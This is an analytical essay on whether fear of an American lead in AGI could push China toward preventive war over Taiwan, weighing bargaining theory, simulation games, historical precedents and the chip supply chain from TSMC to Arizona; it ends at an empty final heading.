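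For example, suppose two countries have to divide something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner takes everything in both years, and each side loses 20 from the fighting. The declining country has a 70 percent chance of winning in the first year, so it can expect 120 from a war (70 percent of 200, minus 20). In the second year its chance falls to 20 percent, and it could expect nothing from a war (20 percent of 100, minus 20), so its rival could then give it almost nothing without provoking one. Even if the rival gave it the entire 100 in the first year, the declining country would get only about 100 in total from peace, which is less than the 120 it can expect from fighting in the first year.

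Both countries would prefer a deal that gave the declining one 65 each year. It would receive 130 in total instead of the 120 it could expect from war, and its rival would receive 70 instead of 40. But the declining country knows from the start that its rival would have no reason to keep to the deal in the second year.

The result depends on how steep the decline is. If the declining country still had a 50 percent chance of winning in the second year, a war that year would be worth 30 to it, and the rival would have to keep offering at least that much. The two could agree on a peaceful division. So the theory applies to AGI only if an American lead would leave China far weaker, fairly suddenly, and for a long time.

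*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could solve the commitment problem by promising not to use such a lead to threaten China's survival. Governments usually back a promise with something they would lose by breaking it, such as their reputation. But a country much more powerful than any other might not need a good reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing if the United States gained from it. Intentions can also change. Xi might trust a promise from Trump and still worry about who will be president in 2029, or about what any president would want once nobody could stop him.

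Washington couldn't easily reassure Beijing by pointing out that private companies build American AI. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

Beijing's uncertainty makes the problem less severe. It may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy the Chinese state. Each doubt reduces the loss Beijing expects from peace, so a modest promise might be enough to prevent a war. If Beijing also expects to catch up, as most Chinese technologists do, the promise has to last only until then.

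### The argument that time is running out

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to Taiwan's chip factories. The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's role in chipmaking protects it because an attacker would cut off its own supply. American export controls have weakened the shield by stopping China from buying the best chips made there. China now has less to lose if the factories close, while the United States still gets nearly all its most powerful AI chips from them.

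If Xi concluded that the United States was close to a breakthrough and that China could not catch up at its present pace, he would look for ways to slow the Americans, as they have tried to slow China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to Beijing's 2025 restrictions on exports of rare earth metals and magnets as a sign that it is increasingly willing to disrupt American supply chains. An invasion of Taiwan might appeal to Xi because it could both achieve unification and make the contest in AI more equal.

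He would also have a reason to hurry. TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona and has promised to invest more than $100 billion in the United States. For now, even chips made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the stage that joins them to memory and other parts. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, an attack on Taiwan would do less to slow American AI. They also list political events in the same few years: the PLA's 2027 goals, a Party congress in late 2027 that may be Xi's last as leader, and presidential elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

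The two analysts expect politics to remain Beijing's main consideration and don't predict a war. They consider it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent, and they cite China's weak economy and doubts about the PLA as reasons for him to wait. They argue that AGI would add to the pressure if he came to believe it was imminent.

The logic is sound as far as it goes, but the window for an attack may be narrower than its proponents suggest. A war in Taiwan would stop the production of new chips but not affect those already in American data centres. If AGI were a year away, the Americans might build it with the chips they had. If it were 15 years away, they would have time to build factories elsewhere. An attack would make sense only if AGI were several years off, and forecasts are least reliable in that range.

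In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), Sherry Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, whose claim to the island never depended on its economic value. But American companies depend on Taiwan more each year. Nvidia's next AI system relies on 150 suppliers there, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first self-designed chip.

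Hsiao's best evidence is that China seems to be preparing to do without Taiwan's factories. Chinese regulators have considered a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. She reasons that this would be a strange policy if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chips.

That is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to capture the factories. It is much weaker against Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who worry that China would invade to deprive America of them. The policy Hsiao describes could reduce what China would lose if missiles destroyed TSMC's factories, because China would no longer be using them. But her other point gives Xi a reason for caution, since the United States is more likely to fight for Taiwan the more its AI industry depends on the island.

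Hsiao also mentions that the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing. This affects the argument more than anything about factories, because a leader who thinks his country is catching up isn't in the position of the declining country in the example.

### A rough test

The disagreement is easier to follow with the beliefs written out as an inequality. Fear of AGI would be enough to justify war only if

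a × d × s × L > C

Here a is the chance that AGI is near, d is the chance that it would give the United States a decisive advantage, and s is the chance that an attack on Taiwan would slow the Americans enough to matter. L is the loss China would suffer from such an advantage. C is everything Xi expects to lose by fighting, minus the gains he expects apart from slowing the Americans, such as unification. The figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates of what Xi believes.

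| What Xi believes | a | d | s | a × d × s | L must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is doubtful | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 56 times C |
| AGI is near and an attack might delay it, but it is probably not decisive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 7.4 times C |
| AGI is near and decisive, but an attack would probably not delay it enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 12 times C |
| AGI is near and decisive, and an attack has an even chance of delaying it enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 2.5 times C |

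For an attack on Taiwan to make sense to a sceptical Xi, he would have to fear that an American lead in AGI would be 56 times as bad as the war. Even if he accepted nearly all of the argument for attacking, the lead would have to be about two and a half times as bad.

Even if L is practically infinite, because the Party could lose power or China its independence, a tiny chance of that loss would not be enough to justify a war, since a lost war could also bring down the Party. Suppose the Party's fall is the worst outcome whether or not China fights, and Xi cares only about avoiding it. He should then fight only if the chance that the war ends the Party's rule is below a × d × s, which is 1.8 percent in the first row and about 40 percent in the last. No sensible adviser would tell Xi that a war with the United States carried a risk below 1.8 percent, but some might tell him that it was below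 40 percent.

C matters as much as any belief about AI. If Xi put C at 60, the loss would have to exceed 3,300 on the same scale, given the sceptical figures in the first row. If a stronger army and a hopeless political outlook in Taiwan brought C down to 2, a loss of a little over 111 would be enough. So even weak beliefs about AGI could change a decision that was already very close.

s also tends to fall as a rises. Xi would be surest that AGI was near, and so have the strongest motive to attack, if American AI were visibly improving itself. But by then the Americans would already have the chips that made this possible, and stopping the production of new ones might come too late.

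The most uncertain term is d, because no country has ever had AGI, so nobody can observe whether it would let the United States dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Xi can form some view of a because American companies report their progress in public, and his planners can at least study s because chip factories and their customers are visible.

### Would an American lead be decisive?

Fearon, whose theory explains why a declining country might strike first, doubts that AGI would put China in that position, mainly because of nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a richer country with a larger army could conquer a weaker one. Today the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, whose economy is tiny by comparison, because North Korea could respond with a nuclear attack. Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage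 and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND, an American research institute, and the University of Pennsylvania.

AGI could remove China's nuclear deterrent only by making possible a strike that destroyed all its nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped all of them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. The strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, with no chance to test it beforehand. China could make it harder still with decoys and mobile missiles. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat. AGI might therefore make the United States far richer and better armed than China, but still unable to conquer it.

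Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less confident in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They suggest that humans trying to guess whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to guess how humans could defeat them. They add that a false fear of a disarming strike could still make leaders quick to use force in a crisis. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, likewise thinks that what leaders expect from AGI matters more for peace than what it can do. Fearon's argument would restrain Xi only if he found it convincing. Xi clearly values China's nuclear forces, since he has expanded them, but he could have done so because he trusts them to deter the United States or because he worries they might not.

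Nuclear weapons protect China itself much better than they protect its claim to Taiwan. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might be able to seize disputed territory or stop a rival from seizing it. Xi could therefore fear that American AGI would make it impossible for him ever to take Taiwan by force, which is easier to believe than that it would let the United States conquer China. Fearon also guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance, as the PLA would in crossing the strait. But losing the chance to take Taiwan would be a far smaller loss than being conquered, since China has become a great power without the island.

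Some Americans want to race China to superintelligence because they expect it to bring a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if they are right, China must see an American project as a threat to its existence and has a reason to attack it before it succeeds. The paper adds that China might gamble that the war would stay limited, especially if it used cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The possible targets it mentions include data centres and chip factories, and the most important chip factories are in Taiwan.

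They find only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war: China does not understand what superintelligence would mean, the Americans keep their project secret, or China thinks it has a good chance of winning. The scale of the data centres makes secrecy unrealistic. The other two conditions hold fairly well today, but they may not last. American officials keep telling the world that AI will decide everything, and they may be persuading Beijing.

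Katzke and Futerman hope that the danger will encourage cooperation. They argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. But it is difficult to convince each side that the other will hold back, which is the commitment problem again.

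Several specialists think a deliberate preventive war is unlikely even if leaders are afraid. Rendall and colleagues expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. They also find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

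Taiwan is a partial exception to the first of these objections. Its most advanced chip factories are at a few sites within easy range of Chinese missiles, and China could hit them without bombing the United States. But Xi would still need to know how close the Americans were to AGI and decide when to attack.

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask more generally whether AGI could tempt governments into war. Another version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If that is right, an attack would be more likely after one country had built AGI than before,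 and the leading country would be more likely to start it.

### What trailing players did in simulation games

Nobody has observed two governments racing for AGI, so some researchers have simulated it with role-playing games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represented about two years, during which a team divided its research effort among possible advances in AI and chose up to two policies, some of them secret. A facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using dice.

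In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced level of AI. In one typical example, China and Tencent used a cyber operation to halt an American company's research or steal the results. Military force seldom played a large part before the final stage, and when it did, the dispute was usually over Taiwan or a blockade of China. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and seized TSMC's factories. This set American companies back but did not stop AI progress.

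Gruetzemacher and colleagues became much more worried about war as a result. They concluded that a trailing country would probably feel justified in attacking unless it already had an agreement guaranteeing that it would stay independent after the leader succeeded. But such agreements were hard to make credible in the games too. When players agreed to slow down or develop AI together, at least one usually cheated.

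This is weak evidence about Xi. The game's designers also facilitated it and wrote the study, which relies on what three of them remembered. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most of their findings with phrases like "quite a few" instead of counts. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, and many worked on AI or were training to. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The facilitators noticed that players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

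The rules matter even more, because the designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected in reality, to make players aware of catastrophic risks. Every player knew that AI at least as transformative as the steam engine was within reach and that reaching it first could win the game, so a and d in the inequality were close to 1. A player who invaded Taiwan could lose only the game, so C was close to zero. Given these values, it is striking that in about two-thirds of the most recent games the need for computing power did not lead China to seize TSMC.

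Katzke and Futerman cite the same games to support their claim that trailing states would attack, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. The games show that intelligent people who accept the premises often find the case for preventive attack persuasive, but they can't show whether Xi accepts those premises.

### When governments struck and when they held back

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the most worrying precedent. Mueller cites it as a case of desperation leading a country into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel the same way. The parallel is close in some respects. That summer Washington cut off the oil Japan's navy depended on, as it has since cut off many of the chips Chinese AI depends on. Japan's oil reserves would last about two years at most, and an enormous American shipbuilding programme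 was about to leave its fleet far behind. Its leaders knew they would probably lose a long war, but believed their chances would only get worse the longer they waited.

The oil embargo gave Japan a deadline, though, because every month of waiting used up fuel that its ships and aircraft would need in a war. China is short of AI chips, but the PLA can fight without them, and Chinese factories make more and better chips each year. Japan also did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

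Since 1945, governments have used preventive force mostly against countries that could not hit back with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In each case the attacker knew where at least the main targets were and could destroy them from the air. But the results did not always last, and Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear programme after losing its reactor.

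Governments have been more careful with great powers. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some American officers and officials wanted to use that advantage before the Soviet Union caught up, but President Truman refused. This is evidence against the idea that a country with a monopoly will be tempted to attack, though one case cannot disprove it.

American policy towards China's first atomic bomb fits the inequality surprisingly well. The prospect of a nuclear-armed China alarmed President Kennedy in the early 1960s, and his officials studied sabotage and air strikes. In 1963 an American envoy raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. By September 1964 President Johnson's advisers knew a test was close, so a was nearly 1. But a State Department study had concluded that a few Chinese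 bombs would not greatly change the balance of power, which made d low. The Americans could not be sure they had found all the important sites, and an attack would probably only have delayed the programme, so s was low too. Johnson decided to let the test happen, and China exploded its bomb on 16 October. Five years later, during fighting on the Chinese border, Soviet officials asked Americans how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack either.

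The Strategic Defense Initiative is a closer match for AGI, because the threat was a technology that did not yet exist. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to build a shield against nuclear missiles. A working shield would have let the United States attack the Soviet Union without fear of retaliation. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the Americans of trying to disarm his country, but the Soviet Union did not go to war to stop the project. Soviet scientists advised that decoys and extra missiles could defeat the shield for much less than it would cost to build. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine the work to laboratories. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev later signed a treaty on medium-range missiles anyway. Fearon notes that Russia has since responded similarly to American missile defences, by developing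 other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo.

The Soviet leaders had less drastic options than war, and so does Xi, who can steal American research or bargain over chips. But while fear of falling behind didn't make Moscow plan an attack, it did make a war by mistake more likely. In 1983 Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and a NATO exercise that November alarmed some of them, though historians disagree about how close it came to causing a war.

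Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to show that a government might risk nuclear war to stop its position from getting worse. In 1962 Kennedy had photographs of the Soviet missiles and knew roughly when they would be ready, yet he still chose a naval blockade over an air strike. Xi would have much less precise information about American AGI. If he did decide to act, he could similarly apply pressure with a quarantine or blockade of Taiwan instead of starting with an invasion.

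In 1964, Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites, but they expected to consider bombing them very seriously if the two countries started fighting for some other reason. Xi could treat Taiwan's chip factories the same way. Even if fear of American AGI were not enough to make him start a war, it could persuade him, once a crisis over Taiwan had begun, to target those factories or to refuse a compromise that left them working for the Americans. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turns into a war.

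## What would a war over Taiwan do to each side's supply of AI chips?

A long war would cut off most of the new AI chips that American companies need, because Taiwanese factories make the chips and do the packaging they need to work. Data centres elsewhere would keep running, so American AI would slow down but not stop. China would lose fewer chips, but it has far fewer to start with and makes weaker ones. Which country came out ahead would depend on how long the war lasted and how quickly each could expand its own factories.

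### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia's engineers in California design a new chip using software from a few specialist companies, most of them American, and send the finished design to TSMC. In one of TSMC's chip factories, known as fabs, machines print the design layer by layer onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it. A wafer spends about three months in the fab and goes through more than a thousand steps before TSMC cuts it into separate pieces, called dies.

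A die can't run a large AI model by itself, because it holds too little memory. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the dies beside stacks of fast memory, mostly from South Korea, and connects them with very fine wiring. Its main method is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Other companies, many of them also Taiwanese, then build the packages into servers. AMD, an American competitor of Nvidia, relies on at least five Taiwanese companies besides TSMC for its Helios AI system, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

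Kumar (2026) writes in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* that TSMC produces more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. Some of these now come from TSMC's plants abroad, but Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* estimates that about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, are still made in Taiwan. A report described in Taipei Times (2026) traces nearly all the world's AI computing power to a single Taiwanese manufacturer. It attributes 60 percent of that computing power to Nvidia's chips, the next largest shares to Google and Amazon, and a small share to Huawei.

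Switching from Nvidia to another American designer wouldn't help much, because TSMC also supplies the companies that are trying to compete with Nvidia or depend on it less (Lowy Institute, *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy*). Packaging is another bottleneck. Nvidia alone takes about 60 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity (Hart, 2026, *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*). TSMC is adding capacity, but largely in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how former sugarcane fields in Chiayi county are becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

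### How much could Arizona replace?

TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona. President Trump put the total at $365 billion on 4 December, but the company corrected him the same day (Reuters, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The money is for 12 fabs and packaging plants (Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026), only one of which is making chips.

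| Arizona plant | Technology | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | Early work | No public date |
| Fifth fab | 2 nm or newer | Ground broken on 4 December | No public date |
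| First packaging plant | CoWoS and similar | Early construction | Before 2029 |

The sizes in nanometres (nm) are names for generations of chip technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. A16 and A14 come after 2 nm. Most of these dates are from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The second fab's date is slightly earlier than TSMC first planned, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October call.

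Packaging is the biggest gap. In July 2026 the Arizona fab finished some of its first dies for Nvidia's GB300, and TSMC flew them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). It did the same with every other Nvidia Blackwell die it made in Arizona (James, 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*). TSMC hopes to offer CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, there before 2029 (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*). If war broke out in 2027, Arizona would be producing advanced dies with no TSMC plant nearby to turn them into usable AI chips. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to Intel's methods and test them again, which could take many months.

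The Arizona fab is also a generation behind. It can make dies for Blackwell, but Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need the 3 nm process, which won't be running in Arizona until 2027. TSMC develops each new process in Taiwan and introduces it there first. It plans a research centre in Arizona, but if war came before the centre was working, the American fabs might be limited to the processes they already had.

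Money can't speed up the expansion of chip production much. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts." Trump still expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by the end of his term in 2029, and his administration wants American factories to meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by then. Taiwan's government called a 40 percent shift of capacity impossible. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations also doubts the timetable, because Arizona is short of workers and water.

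TSMC is still investing most heavily in Taiwan, where it plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. The blog Live in the Future cites company guidance that about 30 percent of TSMC's output at 2 nm and beyond will eventually come from the United States. It projects that a finished Arizona site would process about 100,000 wafers a month, while Taiwan already has capacity for more than 240,000 at 3 nm and 2 nm alone. A Stimson Center analysis also forecasts that most advanced chips will come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future. Arizona could contribute very little in a 2027 war, but by the early 2030s it could keep American AI growing through one, at a much slower pace than in peacetime.

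### Could China use captured fabs?

China could stop TSMC's production without firing on a fab. A blockade would soon leave Taiwan's power stations short of fuel, and a fab needs constant electricity. Taiwan's government could give TSMC priority over households, but the fabs would also run short of imported chemicals and spare parts. A quarantine that only slowed ships would disrupt chip supply much less, since chips are light and valuable enough to leave by air.

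An invasion would do more damage to the fabs. Most of them are in or near Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, on the western plain that faces China, and the PLA would probably land on that side of the island. A nearby explosion or a long power cut could stop a fab, ruin the wafers inside and leave engineers with months of repairs, because its machines position patterns to within a few billionths of a metre and need almost dust-free air.

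Someone might also disable the fabs on purpose. ASML can reportedly shut down its EUV machines remotely, and the Dutch government has simulated a Chinese invasion to judge how well that would work. Kumar adds that American planners have considered evacuating TSMC's engineers or sending troops to protect the fabs, and that a US Army journal has published a proposal to destroy them. But Taiwan's defence minister said in 2023 that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwanese facilities.

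Even if China captured a fab intact, it would still need the people who know how to run it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, points out that much of TSMC's advantage lies in its engineers' skill and in knowledge that only a few people have. It says Beijing probably couldn't win their cooperation after a war.

Some engineers might cooperate. Liang Mong-song, once a senior researcher at TSMC, became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, in 2017 and did much to improve its technology. But he chose to go, had years to work, and could still buy many foreign machines. Engineers under military occupation would have none of these advantages.

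Supplies would be the hardest problem to solve. A fab needs regular servicing by ASML and by American and Japanese toolmakers, along with very pure chemicals that come largely from Japan. The Dutch, American and Japanese governments would almost certainly ban sales to a fab that China had seized. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would make its factories inoperable. He had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but the factories do depend on foreign suppliers, as he described.

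China might still gain chipmaking knowledge from an invasion. TSMC has a fab in the Chinese city of Nanjing. According to Kumar, the company keeps its most sensitive data on servers in Taiwan and sends it to Nanjing over an encrypted line in a form that works only once. An invading army could seize the data on those servers unless TSMC's staff erased it first. Together, the data and captured machines might help SMIC over the course of a decade, but they wouldn't replace the chips that Chinese companies needed in the year after the invasion.

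Estimates of how long the rest of the world would take to recover vary widely. The essay cites one forecast that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that global processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The longer forecast seems too pessimistic for a war confined to Taiwan, since Samsung and Intel would still be making advanced chips. The shorter one could hold only if their customers redesigned chips quickly and ASML delivered enough machines.

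### What China can make or buy

American export controls have made China less dependent on Taiwan. In 2020 Washington barred TSMC, and any other manufacturer using American technology, from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2022 it restricted sales to all of China of the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China. In December 2024 Washington restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

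The chip rules rely mainly on a score, which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Since 2023 the main limit has been 4,800. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better at running finished models than at training new ones.

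Washington has changed its mind about which AI chips Nvidia can sell to China. It blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department's rules of January 2026 required case-by-case approval and capped sales of the chip to China at half of its sales in the United States. Beijing then restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. A war would threaten these sales because TSMC makes the H200 and Washington would surely stop its sale to China on the first day.

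Chinese companies would then have to rely on SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips. Hart puts SMIC's best stable process one or two generations behind TSMC's. That seems to understate the gap, because SMIC's process is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm, and TSMC has since introduced 5, 3 and 2 nm. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

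Estimates of Huawei's output vary a lot. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The figures that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his investors imply that four of Huawei's best chips do the work of one Nvidia GB300. At that rate, 600,000 Huawei chips would equal about 150,000 GB300s. If China used them for nothing else, that would be enough to train three of the very large models Liang said DeepSeek could not afford.

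Huawei may even be falling further behind Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's that year and 4 percent in 2026. The estimate is a year old, so it may miss recent progress in China. But it compares total computing power, so it accounts for any attempt by Huawei to make up for weaker chips by making more of them.

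Some of Huawei's chips also used dies made in Taiwan, so its production was less independent than it looked. Intermediaries ordered the dies from TSMC without disclosing that they were for Huawei, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them. Fast memory is another weakness. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argued in September 2025 that a shortage of it would limit Huawei's output in 2026 more than a shortage of dies.

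The reported proposal to bar Chinese companies from using foreign chip factories would therefore change less than it seems. Huawei has been unable to order openly from TSMC since 2020, and TSMC already refuses to make the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. A ban would stop Alibaba and ByteDance, which also design their own chips, from placing whatever foreign orders American rules still allow, and would give SMIC more customers. The ban would not stop them from buying Nvidia's chips, so it would not by itself end their dependence on Taiwan.

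### Existing chips and new ones

A war would stop deliveries of new chips, but the chips already in American data centres would still work. Suppose the United States starts a year with 100 units of computing power and plans to add 150, for a total of 250. If only a tenth of the new chips arrive because of a war, it ends the year with 115 units, which is less than half of what it expected but 15 percent more than it started with.

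The one-tenth figure is a guess. The chips could come from stocks outside Taiwan, from Samsung and Intel, and from Arizona if someone else could package the dies made there. The total would be slightly lower in practice, because some of the old chips would fail. If 5 percent failed, the country would end the year with 110.

Progress in AI would slow by less than these figures suggest, because researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, 115 units at the end of the year would do the work of 345 at the start, compared with 750 without a war. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so algorithms might also improve more slowly.

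AI companies spend a large share of their computing power on answering customers' questions, and they could also move some of those chips to research. A company that used 40 percent of its chips for research and 60 percent for customers could move half of its customer chips. It would then have 70 percent of its chips on research, 75 percent more than before, without buying any. Customers would object, but the government might insist on the change during a war.

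China would start with much less computing power than the United States. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in Epoch's database of large AI clusters and China had about 15 percent. The database covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and Liang Wenfeng's estimate that China works with a twentieth of the computing power implies a wider gap. The table shows what might follow if China starts with 20 units of computing power to America's 100 and Chinese factories can add 10 in the first year of a war. These assumptions and the figures in the table are illustrative.

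| Computing power | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, adding 15 every year | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 |
| United States, with additions doubling each year | 100 | 115 | 145 | 205 | 325 |
| China, with additions doubling each year | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 | 170 |

In the first year China's computing power grows by half and America's by 15 percent, but America still has almost four times as much. If China's production doubles each year and America's doesn't increase, China overtakes America in the fourth year. If American production also doubles each year, the United States still has nearly twice as much computing power as China after four years. An attack meant to slow the Americans would therefore take years to put China ahead, and wouldn't do so if the Americans rebuilt quickly.

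### Would the West lose more than China?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt AI in the West far more than AI in China. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that the West gets its best AI chips only from Taiwan, while China spends as much on its own chip industry each year as the entire American CHIPS Act. The act set aside $52 billion in 2022, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductor nationalism and the global chip supply chain*.

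They are probably right about lost growth. American companies buy far more chips from TSMC than Chinese companies do, so they would lose far more. The essay on war timelines adds that Chinese chip production would be hard to stop without bombing the fabs. The US might bomb them, especially if China had destroyed TSMC's fabs, but that would mean attacking the mainland of a nuclear power.

Hendrycks and colleagues go further and suggest that an invasion could give China a decisive advantage in AI and make it the world's only great power. This is much less convincing. China's heavy spending on chips doesn't guarantee that it can produce AI chips. Much of the money goes to ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and years of investment have not overcome SMIC's lack of EUV machines. In the example, China needs four years of doubling to draw even slightly ahead, and does so only if America fails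 to expand.

The comparison also leaves out what China would lose. It could no longer buy Nvidia's chips, smuggled or legal, and foreign toolmakers would stop servicing SMIC's existing machines. The essay's author thinks the United States might even keep a good part of its lead, because China also relies on Taiwan for much of its computing power. But he or she is very unsure and would like someone to model the two countries' production properly. Since Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, TSMC has increased its planned investment in Arizona from $165 billion to $265 billion, though most of that money won't produce chips for years.

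The claim would hold up best in a long war that left Chinese fabs untouched. In a short war, or a blockade lasting a few months, both countries would mostly depend on the chips they already had, and the United States has many more of them.

### The silicon shield

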